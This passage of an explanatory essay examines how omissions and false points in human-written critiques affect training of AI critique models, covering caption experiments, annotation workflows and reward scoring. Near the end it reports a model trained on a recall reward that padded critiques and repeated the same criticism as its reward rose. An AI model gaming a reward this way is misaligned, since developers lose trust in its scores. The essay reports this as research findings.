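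The false points have the opposite problem. Some were added to an intact critique, but others replaced a true correction, so the critique also lost a correct point. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is wearing blue, not white". Critiques of drafts that were already correct had nothing to delete, but the researchers added false points to them too, so more of the training data was damaged in the false-point condition. Because these biases work in different directions, the experiment is good evidence that both kinds of error do harm, but weak evidence about which does more.

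The omissions were also large. The experts' critiques averaged 27 to 63 words, depending on the aspect of the video, so one point was often much of the critique. The deletion instructions also favoured removing points that conflicted with the caption, which the researchers considered relatively significant. Leaving a minor point out of a long critique would probably do much less damage.

Surprisingly, missing points in critiques made the model much worse at choosing between captions. Cen and colleagues describe changes to the critiques but mention none to the captions or to the labels that show which caption is better. If the captions and labels stayed the same, the damaged critiques must have interfered with a skill that the model was learning from correct examples. The examples may have contradicted each other, with a draft labeled as flawed but described as accurate in a critique. If the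 captions were also rewritten from the damaged critiques, the explanation is simpler, because the supposedly better captions would have contained uncorrected errors.

BLEU-4 adds some uncertainty to the results for writing critiques. It penalises texts that are shorter than the reference, and a model trained on shortened critiques will tend to write shorter ones, so some of the 13-point loss reflects length. But a model that has learned to leave things out would also be likely to write shorter critiques, and BLEU-4 doesn't measure how many real flaws they miss.

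### Making annotators test their critiques

Cen and colleagues attribute the quality of their critiques to a workflow that exposes omissions before the annotator finishes. Experts first label features of the video that are easy to forget, such as camera shake or a change of focus. The model then drafts a caption, and the experts must keep amending their critique of it until the model's revised caption is fully accurate. If the critique misses a flaw, the flaw remains in the revised caption, where the expert can notice it. A vague complaint is likely to produce a bad correction.

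A second expert then reviews the critique and the caption. The pay gives both people a reason to be thorough. Annotators earn $30 for ten videos, lose up to $15 if their accuracy is low, and gain $5 if it is at least 90% on every task. Reviewers start at $15 and earn up to $35 when they have more errors to correct. Managers check some of the reviews, so a reviewer who invents errors to earn more risks being caught.

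The first part of this workflow works only if the expert notices on the second reading what they missed on the first. The experts seldom found anything more to change. Captions took an average of 1.0 to 1.4 rounds, and Cen and colleagues report that 95% were accurate after the first revision. Yet accuracy in choosing the better caption was 73.1% after training on the experts' original critiques and 89.8% after training on the reviewed versions. The reviewers may also have corrected false or vague points, so the improvement may not come only from filling in omissions. Still, it suggests that rereading one's own work doesn't replace review by a second person. The professional translators also found more new errors in a colleague's work than in their own.

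Repeating the loop with a model instead of an expert helped even less. When the trained model criticised and revised its own caption, its score rose only from 16.4 after one round to 18.0 after sixteen. It reached 25.1 when it instead wrote sixteen captions separately and picked the one it rated highest. A model that misses a mistake in one round may well miss it in the next, while separate captions are less likely to contain all the same mistakes.

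RealCritic similarly found that only one of the models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, improved its own answers by criticising them. Some of the others did worse than when they answered the question directly. These models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a round of self-criticism doesn't always improve an answer.

The full workflow is expensive. Cen and colleagues had more than 600 applicants, of whom about 20 became caption writers and about 8 became reviewers. New annotators usually needed one and a half to three months of paid training. Once trained, they spent about 15 minutes on a video, the same as untrained crowd workers who wrote much shorter captions from scratch. Other projects could copy the loop without the long training, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with less skilled people.

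### Why earlier critiques were hard to use

Cen and colleagues argue that earlier projects got poor critiques because annotators had to criticise an answer but never had to use the critique to correct it. They examined MM-RLHF, which includes critiques of answers about videos, and the dataset that OpenAI released with the summary experiment. ChatGPT sorted the critiques by whether they gave enough information to fix the answer, and the researchers checked about 200 from each dataset. They classed 47% of OpenAI's critiques of summaries, 49% of its critiques of other answers and 90% of the non-empty critiques in MM-RLHF as lacking that information.

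One annotator responded to an answer about a story's protagonist with "Describe him more." Another wrote that a summary of reactions to remarks by Donald Trump should include the African Union's response, but not what that response was. The second critique was classified as if an editor would have only the answer and the critique. An editor who also had the source could look up the response, so the critique is more useful than its classification suggests.

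The paper also criticises earlier datasets for skipping mistakes, but these percentages count only missing fixes. A vague critique can still hide an omission. If an annotator writes only that an answer is incorrect, a reader can't tell whether they found one error or several, and an editor who fixes the first may think none remain. Asking for a specific fix for each flaw would make such critiques easier to check.

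### When the human critique becomes the answer key

An omission has a different effect when researchers use a human critique to score other critiques. Wang and colleagues train models to compare two answers, criticise them and pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a model for choosing the answer that people preferred, but with only two options it can often guess correctly and support its choice with a poor critique. Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus if the model's critique resembles the human one.

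OpenAI's GPT-5 mini compares the two critiques by listing the key arguments in each, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counting how many match. Precision here is the share of the model's arguments that also appear in the human critique, not the share that are true. The model gets the bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5 and it picked the right answer.

Suppose the worse answer has five severe flaws, A to E, and the human critique mentions only A and B. The table shows how several entirely accurate critiques would score.

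| Flaws the model mentions | Real flaws found | Measured precision | Measured recall | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Yes |
| A and B | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| A, B, C and D | 4 of 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| A to E | 5 of 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| A, C and D | 3 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| C, D and E | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose a human lists two flaws, A and B, and a model's critique names both plus two other real flaws, C and D. That critique gets the same F1 score as one that names only A, and a lower score than one that names only A and B. Because the bonus is all or nothing, the model isn't penalized in this case for adding C and D, but it gains nothing from them. It loses the bonus if it finds three real flaws that the human missed instead of the two on the list.

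The penalty is harsher when the reference is short. If a critique matches all r points in the reference and makes k others, its F1 score is 2r/(2r+k), so it loses the bonus once k reaches 2r. When the human critique mentions one flaw, a model that mentions the same flaw and two other real ones scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus. The scoring instructions can also shorten the reference. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts as a reference point, but every key argument in the model's critique still counts towards its total.

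Counting only key arguments reduces the problem, because a model can add minor points without lowering its score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on high-quality human critiques, but they mainly discuss the cost of collecting them and possible cultural differences in preferences. Their scoring has no step to check whether an unmatched argument is true. Withholding the bonus after a wrong verdict doesn't restore credit for a real flaw that the annotator missed.

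The same limitation affects their finding that models often choose the right answer for bad reasons, which they report for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They decided whether a critique was flawed by comparing it with the human one, so the models may sometimes have given good reasons that the annotators hadn't thought of.

Omissions can also affect comparisons that no person has critiqued. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main training data came with human critiques. For the rest, a second model trained on those with human critiques predicted the bonus. If annotators regularly overlook a certain kind of flaw, the second model may learn to give critiques no credit for mentioning it, and do the same on the other 127,807 comparisons.

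Even so, the human critiques were useful. Adding the bonus raised a small model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, from an average of 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its figures for the seven benchmarks average 63.4%.) The resulting critiques also led to better revisions. When Gemini used them to edit answers to a set of maths problems, 68.4% of the answers were correct, compared with 67.0% with critiques from a model trained without the bonus. On programming problems, the figures were 87.2% and 82.3%.

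A reference critique can help even if it leaves things out, because judging a critique without one is difficult. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini's judgments matched 49% of these labels when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% when it compared their key arguments with those in a human critique. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

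Other scoring methods don't penalize a model for finding more than the human did. Sun and colleagues check whether each statement is true instead of whether it appears in the reference, so the critique of A, B, C and D would have a precision of 1.0 and the same perfect F1 score as the critique of A and B. The model would still get no credit for finding C and D. To give it credit, someone would have to check the unmatched points and add the valid ones to the reference. The *JuICE* project did something similar when its annotators judged errors that models had marked.

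### Whether to include a doubtful point

Rewarding models for covering as much as possible is a risky way to reduce omissions. Wang and colleagues first used recall alone for the bonus, and one version of recall had agreed with 94% of the labels on the 49 hand-labelled critiques, more than any other measure. But a model trained to maximise recall wrote too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance got worse as its reward went up. Switching to F1 only partly solved the problem, because after long training the model began to repeat the same criticism. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any critique that made the same point several times.

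A short, accurate critique can also be preferable for some purposes. If an editor follows a critique literally, an omission leaves an existing flaw in place, but a hallucinated problem can turn a correct statement into a false one, and the answer may end up worse than before the review. People's critiques have often been more precise than models', so longer critiques aren't necessarily better to learn from, even if they mention more of the real flaws.

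The losses in the video experiment give a rough idea of when annotators should include a doubtful point. Suppose an omission causes the same loss as leaving out a point did in that experiment, and a hallucinated problem causes the same loss as a false point did. An annotator should then include a point only if the chance that it is real exceeds the loss from a false point divided by the sum of the two losses. This threshold is 6.1/(6.1 + 5.7), or 52%, for writing captions, 56% for choosing the better caption and 60% for writing critiques. On these figures, annotators should report most problems they think are more likely real than not, and leave out mere suspicions.

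This threshold shouldn't be used as a general rule because the researchers damaged the two sets of critiques in very different ways. They also tested only one level of each kind of damage and didn't separate severe flaws from minor ones. A wrong detail in a video description is seldom dangerous, but a critique that omits a security hole or drug interaction can do far more harm than a false alarm that someone has to spend time checking. If missing a flaw is ten times as harmful as reporting a false one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

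The right threshold also depends on who uses the critique. A programmer who can test each reported bug can tolerate a few false ones, but a model that imitates the critique can't test and reject them. Nobody has established the best threshold for training. A project that uses its critiques in several ways could ask annotators to list doubtful points separately from confirmed ones. An editor could then investigate both lists, while developers could leave the doubtful points out of the training data until someone had checked them.
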